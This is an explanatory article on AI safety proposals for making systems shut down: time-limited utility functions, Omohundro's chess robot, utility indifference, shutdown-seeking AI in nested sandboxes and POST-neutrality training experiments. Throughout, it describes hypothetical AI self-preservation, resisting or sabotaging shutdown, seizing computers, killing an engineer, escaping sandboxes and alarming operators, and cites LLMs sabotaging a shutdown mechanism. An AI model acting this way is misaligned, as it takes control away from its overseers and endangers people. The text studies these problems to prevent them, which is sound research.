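# Bounded-duration utility functions for AI: whether time limits, hardware restrictions and single-task goals make a system safe

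## What is proposed, and why does it look safe?

A bounded-duration utility function is a rule for scoring outcomes that gives no value to anything that happens after a set time. In AI safety, it is one proposed way to build a very capable but harmless machine. If the set time is the end of December, the system seems to have no reason to stop anyone from switching it off in January, or to spend the autumn gathering power for the following decade. Such proposals usually also restrict the system to one computer and give it a single finite job as its goal.

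The AI researcher Steve Omohundro described an early version in a March 2008 talk, *AI and the Future of Human Morality* (transcript in Omohundro 2009). His system runs on one machine for a year, plays one game of chess and switches itself off. He had expected such a design to be trivial, but changed his mind before the talk because Carl Shulman, a researcher on risks from AI, pointed out that the system could never be quite certain it had met its own conditions. The design is still worth stating carefully, because each part has its own rationale and a flaw in one does not necessarily undermine the others.

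### The expected utility maximiser

The argument starts from a model of choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s and that other economists and statisticians later extended. An agent in this model has a utility function U, which gives every possible outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. Separately, it has probabilities P, its beliefs about what would follow from each action. It picks the action a with the highest expected utility, that is, the average utility of the possible outcomes o, weighted by their probabilities:

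EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

To say that such a system "wants" something is shorthand for how this calculation ranks its options. Suppose a win at chess counts as 1 and anything else as 0. An opening that wins 60 per cent of the time has an expected utility of 0.6, so the system chooses one that wins 70 per cent of the time instead. If it can raise its chances to 80 per cent by also taking over a neighbour's computer before the game, it does that, because the formula doesn't distinguish chess moves from other actions.

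Omohundro argues that a real AI would maximise expected utility because any other pattern of choice wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off. Adam Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* sets out the general argument: a series of trades can lead an agent that does not maximise expected utility to a guaranteed loss; sophisticated systems are unlikely to be open to such exploitation, because it would interfere with acting competently; so they are likely, though not certain, to be maximisers.

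No machine could carry out the full calculation. According to *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (Omohundro, 2011), it takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N computational steps, for N moments in time, S possible sensations and A possible actions. With ten of each, that is 10^21 steps. Real systems must therefore approximate. In *Minds Making Minds*, Omohundro (2011) says that approximate systems show the same tendencies as the ideal, but that their builders can impose constraints on them, an approach he calls safety by "controlled irrationality".

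### A robot that only plays chess

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), a widely read paper on how goal-driven machines behave, opens with a chess-playing robot that will resist being turned off, break into other machines, copy itself and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. These are instrumental subgoals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve its goal, even though nobody programmed them into it.

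In his 2011 slides, Omohundro gives the chess robot an explicit utility function, the sum of the ratings of the opponents it beats. Beating players rated 2400 and 2500 yields 4900, each further win adds more, and the sum has no upper limit. If the robot is unplugged, it therefore loses the ratings it would have gained from all later wins. More computers would let it play more and better games, as would copies of itself, provided that the copies' games count. The robot resists a programmer's attempt to make it play checkers as well, because that would take time away from chess.

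Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced each step to a conditional. If your goal is to play good chess, and being off means you play none, then you should try to stay on. If your goal is to play good chess, and more resources help, then you should try to get more. The reasoning is hard to fault, but each conditional has two premises, and the second ("being off means you play none", "more resources help") is a claim about how the world affects a particular goal. A designer who writes a goal for which that premise is false blocks the conclusion. Omohundro himself says the drives do not apply to "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off.

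In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) sorts the subgoals into self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement. He notes that the chess robot's utility function gives murder no negative weight, so if the robot expects an engineer to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the engineer.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from a research project at Utrecht University, objects to Omohundro's whole story. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space for which its programmers defined it. More computing power lets such a program search more chess positions, but stealing a computer is outside that search space. This is right about ordinary chess engines, but it doesn't apply to Omohundro's robot, whose options include reading chess books and hiring tutors,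 and still less to the harmless version. A system that must recognise its own hardware, count off a year and identify the world champion already has a goal about the world outside the board.

### The four clauses

In the harmless version, the chess system may run only on particular hardware and for only one year. At the end of the year it plays the current world champion and then turns itself off. Omohundro wrote all of this into the utility function, so that leaving that hardware or failing to switch off after the year counts as a terrible outcome. He expected the machine to study for a year, play its game and stop.

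He gave the design in words. The time limit is easy to put in symbols. Let u(t) be the value of what happens on day t. For the unlimited robot,

U = u(1) + u(2) + u(3) + … without end,

and for a system with a bounded duration of T days,

U = u(1) + u(2) + … + u(T), with u(t) = 0 for every t after T.

With this time limit, two futures that are the same up to day T have the same utility, however much they differ later, so it is never worth giving up utility before T for effects that come only after T. Investments also become less worthwhile as the deadline nears. For example, an upgrade might reduce utility by 10 units at first and then add 0.1 a day, making up the loss after 100 days. A robot with no time limit would install it on any day, but one whose utility function stops at day 365 has no reason to install it once fewer than 100 days remain.

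The clause about switching off goes further than this formula. A pure bounded-duration system is indifferent to whether it is running on day 366. Omohundro's system is averse to running then, because its utility function in effect subtracts a large penalty if the machine is still on after the year, and so depends on one fact from beyond the deadline. An indifferent system will not fight the off switch for the sake of the future, but it has no incentive to press the switch either. An averse system does have that incentive, and a maximiser has no natural point at which to stop acting on it.

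The clauses look well aimed at the chess robot's conditionals. The hardware clause targets copying and theft of computing power, since a copy on another machine now brings a large loss instead of extra games. The one-year clause removes the reason to stay on indefinitely and build up reserves. Limiting the system to a single game removes the value of more chess, and therefore the reason to build a second robot or run for longer. The last clause reverses the strongest subgoal, staying on, by giving the system something close to the "perverse" goal that Omohundro exempts from his argument.

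The third clause is ambiguous because Omohundro has the system *play* the champion but doesn't say it must win. Merely playing would take very little preparation, while a system that needs to win can always raise its chances a little further. Most readers will assume the goal is to win, since a year of study would otherwise be pointless.

### The case for the design

The best argument for the design is that it gives the system no motive to get around its time limit. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro warned that an intelligent system treats any barrier between itself and its goal as a problem to solve. If it is denied access to its own source code, for example, it may build an assistant that runs the improved algorithms. A time limit within the goal is not a barrier in this sense, because the system places no value on anything that happens after the year ends.

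Omohundro calls the utility function a system's "most precious possession", which the system will protect from both stray cosmic rays and hostile programmers. This tendency is a danger in the chess robot, but here it helps the designer, because a system whose utility function includes the limits will protect those limits too.

The design also spares its builders from having to define human values or list forbidden acts, both of which are very hard. Omohundro showed in 2012 how badly such lists work. If a chess robot is given a revulsion against coming within ten feet of a cash machine, it still has a use for money, so it robs people from ten feet away. If it is forbidden to take things by force, it may hire someone else to do it. Each ban leaves the underlying incentive in place. The time limit and the single game reduce the incentive itself, since a system with one game to play and no future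 to provide for has far less use for money. The hardware restriction is weaker in this respect because it is a ban, and extra computing power would still help with the game.

A limited machine might also be useful for developing less limited ones. Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, compares such machines to the wooden form that supports a stone arch until it is complete and stable, and is then removed. Early systems under tight limits would help to model human values and to construct safety proofs for successors with fewer limits. A machine like the chess player would therefore only need to be safe and clever enough to help with the next step.

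### Limits in time, in value and in effort

"Limited goal" can mean several things, and the four-clause design mixes them. A goal is bounded in time if nothing after a set date counts. It is bounded in value if utility has a maximum. It is bounded in effort if the system has a reason to stop spending resources on it.

A goal can have a time limit, a maximum utility or a limit on effort without having the other two. "Win as many games as possible by 31 December" has a deadline but no built-in maximum, so a system with that goal has every reason to seize computers on 1 January, and to do it fast. "Beat the world champion once, whenever you can" has a maximum, say a utility of 1, but no deadline, so the system has reason to stay on until it wins. A goal with both a deadline and a maximum still doesn't limit effort. If the system has a 0.99 chance of winning this year's game and another data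 centre would raise that to 0.999, expected utility goes up by 0.009. A maximiser would take even this tiny gain, because nothing in the function subtracts utility for using the data centre. A designer who wants to limit effort has to add that to the function, for example by subtracting a little utility for every unit of energy or computing time.

Omohundro's 2008 system has a deadline, and its goal has a natural maximum because it plays only one game. Its only limit on effort is the hardware clause, which restricts where the program runs but doesn't limit its use of money, electricity or help from other people. AI safety researchers call a goal a *task* if a system can meet it as fully as possible within bounded space, time and effort. It is not obvious that one game against the champion is a task in this sense.

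### In the goal, on the machine, in training

A restriction such as a one-year limit can also apply to the goal, the machine or the training. A limit in the goal means that the system places no value on anything that happens after the year ends. A limit on the machine might be a timer that cuts the power on day 365, whatever the system values. The unlimited chess robot would still have its unlimited goal with such a timer attached, and it would have a year to get around the timer. A limit in training means that the system earned reward only for what happened within a year.

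Omohundro's 2011 slides similarly distinguish "internal preferences" from "internal constraints", such as provable safety properties and hardware restrictions, and from "external forces", such as monitoring and sandboxing (running a program in a sealed-off environment). Preferences are limits in the goal, while the other two act on the machine. In 2008 all the limits had been preferences. The companion slides, *Minds Making Minds*, present constraints as the immediate tool, preferences as the medium-term one and external forces as the long-term one.

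That list does not include training, but the same slides contain a model that fits it. A "shaper", which may be evolution, a parent or an AI researcher, considers a class of systems with limited computing power and chooses the one whose behaviour scores best on the shaper's own utility function. If the shaper counts only one year, it gets a system that does well over one year, but the model does not specify what the system would do in the second year, or whether it has any preference about that year.

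### What became of the proposal

The 2011 slides drop the chess game and the calendar year and keep the other restrictions as properties for engineers to prove: the program will run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably in specified conditions and limit its self-improvement to specified types. A fifth property extends these to any computation the program starts. This closes a gap in the 2008 version, which did not rule out a helper program on someone else's computer.

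In 2012 Omohundro returned to the idea of limits in the goal, describing systems whose values allow them to run only on particular hardware, for a particular period, and on a fixed budget of energy and other resources. The budget was new, and it limited effort in a way the chess design did not. He thought such systems were likely to be safe, but acknowledged that they could not respond creatively to the unexpected and would be less powerful than systems without these limits.

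By 2014, Omohundro's emphasis had shifted to proof. The abstract of his article *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* refers to "provably safe but limited autonomous systems". *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) generalised the aim to systems that provably satisfy whatever requirements humans specify.

*We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (Omohundro 2013), an extract from the preprint of the 2014 article, explains why he came to want limits in the system's goal as well as in its hardware. A proof about a machine is only as good as the model of the machine it relies on, and a system with a motive to escape will look for points where the model and the hardware differ. He cites a demonstration in which one virtual machine extracted a secret key from another on the same host by watching side effects in the instruction cache. So the system should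 also "want" to obey its limits. Even then, it may fail to find the actions that keep it within them, and it will interpret any limit in its goal according to its own understanding of the world. If it is wrong about which machine is the specified one, or about whether a year has passed, it can break the limit its designers intended while obeying the limit as it understands it.

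## Why might the system refuse to switch itself off, and can that be repaired?

A machine can overrun its year because its clock is wrong. Carl Shulman's objection is that it may also overrun because it knows its clock could be wrong. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro describes the chess system at the end of its year, about to turn itself off. It has played its game and the date looks right, but its model of the world may be mistaken. Its opponent may have been an impostor, or a simulation may have made it think it had played. Physicists may be wrong about space and time, so that a year has not passed. If any of this is true, stopping is a serious mistake that the system can't correct once it is off. So it investigates first, and Omohundro feared that it might try to use up all the resources in the universe doing so.

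He thought the doubts were reasonable. A sufficiently intelligent system would know that Lord Kelvin supposedly declared in 1900 that there was nothing new to discover in physics, shortly before relativity and quantum mechanics. It would also know that physicists still can't say what dark matter and dark energy are, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that, on certain assumptions, we are probably living in a simulation.

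### A doubt that never reaches zero

Cromwell's rule is the advice never to give a factual claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. The reason for the rule lies in Bayes's theorem, the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E:

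P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

If a hypothesis H starts with probability 0, no evidence E can raise that probability. A system that began certain its clock was right would stay certain even after seeing a hundred calendars with a different date. A system that learns from evidence therefore has to keep a little doubt about every matter of fact, including whether its year is over.

Whether that doubt keeps it running depends on the stakes. Let p be the chance that stopping now is a mistake, L the loss if it is, and c the penalty for running past the year. If the system stops, it expects to lose p × L. If it runs on, it avoids that loss but pays the penalty in the likely case that the year really is over, so it expects to lose (1 − p) × c. It therefore continues when

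p × L > (1 − p) × c

As an invented example, suppose p is one in a million and c is 100, so the right-hand side is just under 100. If L is a billion, the left-hand side is 1,000 and the system continues. If L is a million, the left-hand side is 1 and the system stops. The decision changes at a loss of about 100 million, which is a million times the penalty.

So Cromwell's rule alone does not defeat the design. Omohundro assumed that the consequences of a mistaken stop would be enormous, but his own description attaches the heavy penalties to leaving the machine and running past the year. A mistaken stop loses at most the value of one game of chess. With a large c and a modest L, the system switches off on time despite its doubts. The refusal that worried Shulman arises only if the designer made the game worth vastly more than the time limit or left utility without an upper bound. Without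 that bound, some far-fetched hypothesis may carry stakes large enough to make up for its tiny probability.

If the system loses c only once, for being on at all after the deadline, it incurs the whole penalty in the first second, and staying on longer adds nothing. A system that has overrun slightly, perhaps by accident, then has no reason left to stop. A penalty that grows with every extra hour avoids this problem.

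Before the deadline, the system can check without incurring c. Suppose the system with L at a million, the one that stops on time, can run a check in March that cuts p from one in a million to one in ten million. The check is worth 0.9 units of utility, and the utility function doesn't penalize it. The system therefore has a year to audit clocks, investigate its opponent and fund experiments in physics. This work competes with its chess study for computing time, but the system can avoid that by having other machines or people do the checking.

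Raising the penalty c makes this worse. A penalty of a billion almost guarantees that the system stops at the deadline, but a one-in-a-million chance of a slow clock or a faulty switch then carries an expected penalty of 1,000. That gives the system a strong reason to spend the year making sure the clock and the switch work. It may even have a reason to switch off in the first week without playing the game.

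How much checking is worthwhile varies with the hypothesis. The system can test for the impostor by comparing fingerprints, and after a few checks it gains very little by reducing the remaining doubt. A perfect simulation would look the same as reality under every test, so testing for one has no value and a maximiser wouldn't do it. Other hypotheses, such as a flaw in our theory of time, can be tested, but only with enormous resources. Omohundro's picture of a system that consumes the universe depends on hypotheses of this sort, and on a utility function that doesn't penalise the system for pursuing them.

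### No utility if the world is not as modelled

Omohundro's first idea was to change the utility function so that the system gets no utility if the world differs from what its designers believe. This would in effect set L, the loss from mistakenly stopping in a simulated world, to zero.

Omohundro soon doubted this fix as well. In the film *The Matrix*, the hero can take one pill and stay in a pleasant simulated life, or take another and learn the unpleasant truth. An agent weighing two models of reality, one with plenty of utility and one with none, gains nothing by finding out that it lives in the second. If finding out requires any resources, the agent will prefer to act as though it lived in the first. He found it disturbing that a system's desires might affect how it updates its beliefs, and said he didn't know what to make of it.

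The arithmetic is less mysterious than he feared. Let p now be the chance that the world is not as modelled. Under the patch,

EU(a) = (1 − p) × U(a) + p × 0

where U(a) is the expected utility of action a if the model is right. The factor (1 − p) is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which one comes out on top. The system makes the same choice whether p is one in a million or 99 per cent. Its beliefs can be perfectly accurate, but they no longer influence what it does. That is welcome when the belief is a far-fetched doubt about simulations. It is much less welcome when engineers show the system that its calendar is two months out, because the system may agree with them and carry on as before.

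The patch also doesn't stop all of the checking, because the factor drops out only if the system cannot affect whether the world is as modelled. The system can't change the laws of physics, but it can make sure that its opponent is the real champion. The patch gives it a reason to do so, since a game against an impostor is now worth nothing.

The designers then have to define "as modelled", because every model of the world is wrong somewhere. If any error reduces utility to zero, the system gets zero utility whatever it does, so it has no reason to obey the hardware restriction or the time limit. If only certain errors count, the designers have to list them in advance.

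### Making off worth as much as on

Tyler, in *Stopping Superintelligence*, an undated talk, called Omohundro's analysis "sloppy". He argued mainly that the designers control the utility of being off and can set it equal, at every moment, to the expected utility of being on. The system would then have little reason to avoid stopping, however large the stakes. This removes L from the inequality above. Tyler also claimed that a well-built agent wouldn't act on such doubts without good evidence for them. That claim is less convincing, because a maximiser will act on a tiny probability if the loss is large enough.

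To address the *Matrix* problem, Tyler suggested assigning more utility to being off than to concluding that the world is an illusion. But this attaches utility to a conclusion the system itself reaches, and so gives it a reason to steer its own reasoning, which was Omohundro's original worry. Tyler was otherwise optimistic and thought it reasonably tractable to build a superintelligent machine that switches itself off at a set time. He recommended stopping such machines regularly for inspection, though he expected their owners to resist because the machines would be so useful.

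The formal version of Tyler's idea is called utility indifference. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford at the time, proposed adding a correcting term to the utility function:

U = U_on if the system keeps running

U = U_off + θ if it stops, where θ = E(U_on) − E(U_off)

Suppose the chess system expects 40 units of utility from continuing to run and 3 from stopping. The correction θ then adds 37 to the utility of stopping, so both options are worth 40. If the system later suspects that its opponent was an impostor, and this raises the expected utility of continuing to 400, θ rises to 397 and the options remain equal.

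Nate Soares, Armstrong and two colleagues analysed the idea in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*. They wanted an AI to do more than not resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four requirements: the system should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, should not manipulate or deceive its programmers, should tend to repair safety measures that break, and should preserve the programmers' control as it changes over time. An indifferent system has no motive to do the last two. If the off switch breaks and repairing it would lower the system's utility by one unit, the repair brings no gain to offset that loss. If the system writes an improved version of itself, it will leave out the shutdown code if doing so saves some memory.

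The correction can also create a bad incentive. Because the system gets the same expected utility whether or not someone stops it, a plan's value is its expected utility in the cases where nobody stops the system. Suppose the chess system has a 60 per cent chance of winning. If it arranges for an assistant to press the off switch whenever the game is going badly, it wins nearly all the games in which nobody presses the switch. The plan looks close to a certain win, although the system plays no better. Designers can prevent this by calculating the correction as if an outside event had disabled the switch. But the system then plans as though nobody will stop it, and won't, for example, avoid starting work that would be dangerous to leave half done.

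Indifference is also fragile. Thornley (2024) points out in *The shutdown problem* that if an agent is indifferent between two options, even a tiny improvement to one makes it prefer that one. The correction therefore has to be exactly right at all times. If θ is 36.9 when it should be 37, the system again has a reason to avoid the off switch.

Thornley proves three theorems about how general the problem is. The first concerns an agent that can influence whether its shutdown button is pressed. If it prefers the button unpressed, it will try to prevent the pressing, and if it prefers the button pressed, it will try to cause it. Suppose the agent values staying on at 10 and shutdown at 9. If leaving the button alone means a 50 per cent chance of shutdown, the expected value is 9.5. Cutting that chance to 10 per cent raises the expected value to 9.9, so the agent interferes. The second theorem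 suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed. By the third, a more patient agent will sacrifice more now to control the button later. A system that places no value on anything after a deadline is extremely impatient, so Thornley's analysis implies that it is somewhat safer but less useful.

Thorstad doubts that these results apply to a system that someone has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request also carries information, because people who urgently ask a machine to stop probably have a reason. A machine that cares about their interests will therefore treat the request as evidence that continuing could do harm. This is a fair criticism of the theorems, but it offers little help with the chess system, which was attractive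 because nobody had to give it human values. That system would treat an engineer's announcement that the year is over only as more evidence about the date, and would allow that the engineer might be part of the simulation.

### Systems whose main goal is to be off

A bolder repair is to make shutdown the system's main goal. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter raised this idea in 2016, and Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson developed it in *Shutdown-seeking AI*. Unlike Omohundro's system, which is averse to running on day 366, a shutdown-seeking system is averse to running on any day. It does its job only because it can't reach the off switch or because its owners have promised to press it once the job is done.

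In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, a 2026 conference paper, Conitzer describes placing the AI inside two nested sandboxes, with a simple and reliable off button in the space between them. The designers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak, so that any ability that would worry them is enough to break out of it. To guard against unrestricted internet access, for instance, they can set up a web page that shuts the AI down when it visits, and tell the AI the address. To guard against manipulation, they can supply puzzles about other people's beliefs and intentions that are easier than manipulating a real person, and let a correct solution open the inner sandbox. A dangerously strong AI reaches the button and switches itself off, while a weak one can't reach it and so turns to its second goal, which is to be helpful.

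Conitzer informally lists the conditions that would make this safe. For every dangerous level of ability, a lower level must be enough to escape the inner sandbox. The developers must test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger. That AI must press the button immediately, and the developers must then stop building stronger ones. If all of this holds, nobody ever creates a dangerous AI. Conitzer calls the assumptions strong, and each one can fail. Developers may overlook a dangerous ability, abilities may increase suddenly, or the AI may hesitate. After an AI shuts itself down, a company that wants the work done may also restart it in a tougher sandbox.

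Shulman's doubt returns here in a new form, because the system can still be uncertain whether it will really stop, even though it no longer doubts that stopping is right. Conitzer worries that it may gather resources to make sure that the button has worked, or start up other powerful AIs to confirm its shutdown. A system whose only goal is to press the button may find a way to press it and stay on, while one whose only goal is to be off may blow up the world to make certain. He suggests combining the two goals, so that the system aims to shut down by pressing the button. The system may also consider whether the sandboxes are part of a simulation, or whether it should first help similar AIs elsewhere to shut down, in the hope that they would do the same for it.

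Conitzer also wants the system to shut down quickly, which addresses the doubt better than the sandboxes do. Suppose being off is worth 1, and each minute of delay subtracts 0.001. If the button has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, checking it can gain at most 0.000001, so even a minute of checking loses more than it gains. The chess design had no such penalty for delay before the deadline. The numbers still depend on the designers defining "off" correctly, and a system trained to complete every objective may put off the shutdown until it has finished its second goal. That concern is realistic, because *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that some current models sabotage a shutdown mechanism in order to finish a simple task.

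Apart from the safety risks, the AI may waste time trying to escape, although Conitzer expects that designers can make it rational to give up early. It may also work well for years, then find a way out and disappear after people have come to depend on it, so he prefers puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves. Thornley's definition of the shutdown problem rules out this approach, because it requires that the agent not try to cause the shutdown button to be pressed. A system with a strong preference for being switched off can bring this about by alarming its operators. Thorstad drops the requirement because he does not assume that it is undesirable for a system to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

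### Preferences only between histories of equal length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, instead proposes training a system to have preferences only between histories of the same length, where a history is everything the system does and encounters up to its shutdown. The system may prefer winning a game to losing one if both histories end on day 365, but it has no preference between any history that ends on day 365 and any that ends on day 400. Thornley calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST).

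He defines a system as preferring X to Y if it always chooses X, and as lacking a preference if it chooses between them at random. Lacking a preference differs from being indifferent. An indifferent system starts to prefer an option when someone adds a small bonus to it, while a POST system still chooses at random between two histories of different lengths even if the longer one contains ten more victories. Such a system has gaps in its preferences, so it isn't an expected utility maximiser in the sense used so far, and a trader might lead it through a series of swaps that leaves it worse off. It can protect itself by making a plan in advance and sticking to it.

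A system that chose at random between stopping and resisting would resist half the time, so random choice alone would not guarantee shutdown. Thornley's answer is that in realistic situations the system can't choose the length of its history outright and can only shift the odds. He proves that POST, together with some further conditions, implies Neutrality, which means roughly that the system never gives up something it values to shift probability between different lengths.

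*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a 2026 study that tests the idea, gives the example of an AI summarising a legal case. It has a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown, in which case its work will score 3, and a 35 per cent chance of a later one, in which case it will score 9. It can spend time writing a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25 per cent, but this lowers the scores to 1 and 7. Its expected score is 0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 9 = 5.1 without the script and 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 7 = 5.5 with it. A system that maximises expected score therefore writes the script, but a neutral system doesn't, because the script lowers its score whether shutdown comes early or late.

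Neutrality applies only when both options give some chance to the same set of running times. Cromwell's rule helps the designer here, because a system that is never certain when it will stop assigns every running time a little probability and so meets the condition.

Thorstad objects that this way of choosing makes a system less useful. He compares it to a bad argument for tax evasion: whether or not you go to jail, you will be better off having kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument ignores that paying affects whether you go to jail. In his example, an agent has two moves in which to collect coins and can gain three more moves by pressing a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins on the board, while a neutral one presses it only some of the time. Even if the designers put a thousand coins within reach of the longer run, the neutral agent still doesn't favour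 pressing the button, so there is no limit to how many coins it can miss. This could make a general assistant much less useful, but it matters much less for a machine that its designers never want to run for more than a year.

### Training a system to be neutral

The training method gives less reward to a system that keeps choosing the same length. The system goes through a series of runs in identical surroundings. In run i, with k possible lengths, its reward is

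λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × s / m

where s is its score, m is the best possible score for the length it chose, n is how often it has already chosen that length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run twice earns 0.9 times the normal reward for a third long run and about 1.11 times for a short one. It can't tell from its surroundings what it chose before, so it does best by choosing at random. Dividing by m removes the advantage that longer runs would otherwise have.

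*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley and colleagues, 2025) tried this on very simple agents that moved around a grid. The agents learned both to vary the length of their runs and to pursue their goals well within each one. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to neural networks and language models, measuring neutrality and usefulness. The neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it is 0 when the agent always chooses the same one and 1 when it splits its choices evenly. Usefulness is the share of the available score that the agent achieves, given the length it chose.

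The grid agents collected coins of different values and could step on a button that delayed shutdown. The team trained them with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, using five runs of 100 million steps for each condition. It then tested them on new grids.

| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
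| A2C, new reward | 0.769 | 0.742 |

A score of 0.75 corresponds to a split of roughly 79 to 21, so the agents' choices were far from even, but they still differed sharply from those of ordinarily trained agents. The rise in usefulness surprised the team. The ordinary agents did better on the grids they had trained on and worse on new ones, and the researchers suspect that random choice kept the other agents from memorising the training grids. The rise doesn't answer Thorstad, because the team measured usefulness for a given length of run. The team acknowledges that the total expected score would be closer to what people normally mean by "usefulness", but an agent would have to prefer longer runs to do well on that measure.

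The results for language models have changed since April 2026, when the first version of the study reported near-perfect neutrality. The researchers later found that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of those results. They reran the experiments with larger models, shuffled the options and had the models reason before answering. On 7 October 2026 they published new figures for four models: Qwen3-14B, Gemma 4 12B, Granite 4.2 8B and gpt-oss-20b.

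Each model trained on 2,048 written scenarios. Most scenarios offered four choices: early or late shutdown, each with better or worse work. The models should choose at random between the two better options and avoid the worse ones. On 500 new scenarios, neutrality was between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 for models trained on an ordinary reward. Usefulness was at least 0.99 in every case.

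In a second set of 500 scenarios, like the legal summary, the models could sacrifice quality to influence when shutdown came, which is closer to the real worry. Their training had included no such gambles. The share of answers that sacrificed quality this way was 5 to 20 percentage points lower with the new reward than with ordinary training, depending on the model. In a follow-up where the models had less to gain from the sacrifice, the share was 17 to 27 points lower. All four models moved in the direction that Thornley's theory predicts, though one moved only slightly, and the theory calls for a system that never makes this sacrifice. The models were also choosing from a list of options in a story. Nobody has yet shown that a capable agent with this training leaves a real off switch alone when it has a strong reason to interfere.

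Thornley intends POST as a failsafe for systems that have learned the wrong goals, so it must hold even when other training has failed. He argues that it should be easier to instil than good values because it is a simple condition and trainers can easily observe how long a run lasts. This is plausible, but the team has not yet tested POST against the alternatives.

Under the proposal, the designers of Omohundro's chess machine would have to add an external timer to shut it down after a year. A neutral system won't use resources either to postpone shutdown or to bring it about, so they can't rely on it to switch itself off. When the timer is about to cut the power, the system may still suspect that its opponent was an impostor. But it gains nothing by disabling the timer, because it can save that effort by letting the timer run and investigating only if the power happens to stay on. The size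 of L no longer matters, because L is a difference between a shorter history and a longer one.

The system still has a reason to keep checking before the deadline. Among histories that all end on day 365, it prefers those in which it has certainly played the real champion, and it has the whole year to make sure.

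## Can a single task ever be finished?

The chess machine has a year to make sure it beats its opponent, and its utility function doesn't specify when it is sure enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the same problem with a much simpler task, in which a broomstick has to fill a cauldron with water.

He also wrote *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, which defines a task as a goal that a system can meet fully within bounded space, time and effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task, because every paperclip counts, wherever and whenever it exists, and more effort always produces more of them.

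### The broomstick and the deadline

In Disney's version of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Yudkowsky adds a deadline of 1pm and supposes that the broomstick maximises expected utility. Its utility function is roughly this:

U = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full at 1pm

U = 0 otherwise

The broomstick can always make success slightly more likely by adding another bucket, because it never becomes certain that the cauldron is full. Its cameras may be faulty, or its memory of filling the cauldron may be wrong, and by Cromwell's rule it can't give these possibilities zero probability. This is true even though its goal looks like a task, since it concerns one cauldron, nothing after 1pm counts, and the utility can't exceed 1. In the invented figures below, the broomstick doubles its effort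 at each step.

| Buckets | Chance of success | Gain from the extra buckets | Score if each bucket costs 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | | 0.989 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.997 |
| 40 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 0.9959 |
| 80 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 | 0.99199 |

If using more buckets carries no penalty, the broomstick prefers 20 to 10, 40 to 20 and 80 to 40. The deadline limits how much the broomstick can do, but gives it a reason to hurry or find help rather than to do less. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a talk at Stanford, Yudkowsky describes the broomstick building more broomsticks so that the cauldron gets filled even if something happens to the first one. It does this because extra broomsticks slightly raise the probability that the cauldron is filled, not because it has a drive to reproduce.

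The chess machine stayed on only if stopping by mistake would be far worse for it than running late. The broomstick keeps going even without that imbalance, because a gain of just 0.00009 is enough to make continuing the better option.

The last column of the table subtracts a penalty for effort. With a penalty of 0.0001 per bucket, the broomstick stops at 20 buckets. At 0.1 per bucket, it would do nothing, since ten buckets would add a penalty of 1 and gain only 0.99. The designer also has to set a penalty for everything the broomstick could use, because if the penalty applies only to buckets that the first broomstick carries, a second one will carry them instead.

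Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, cite a finding by Li that leading AI agents often repeat an action that changes data, such as placing an order, when they can't tell whether the first attempt worked. They did so in 56 to 74 per cent of episodes in which the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. These agents probably don't calculate expected utilities, and the repeats may come from habit more than doubt, but a customer can still end up paying twice.

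### A threshold of 95 per cent

Yudkowsky's remedy changes the decision rule and leaves the utility function alone. The broomstick now accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, which means a probability of at least 95 per cent that the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full. Carrying ten buckets has an expected utility of 0.99, so the broomstick can stop there, and forty buckets no longer count as better. Yudkowsky thinks this makes the goal a task, though the Arbital text includes the qualifier "so far as we know".

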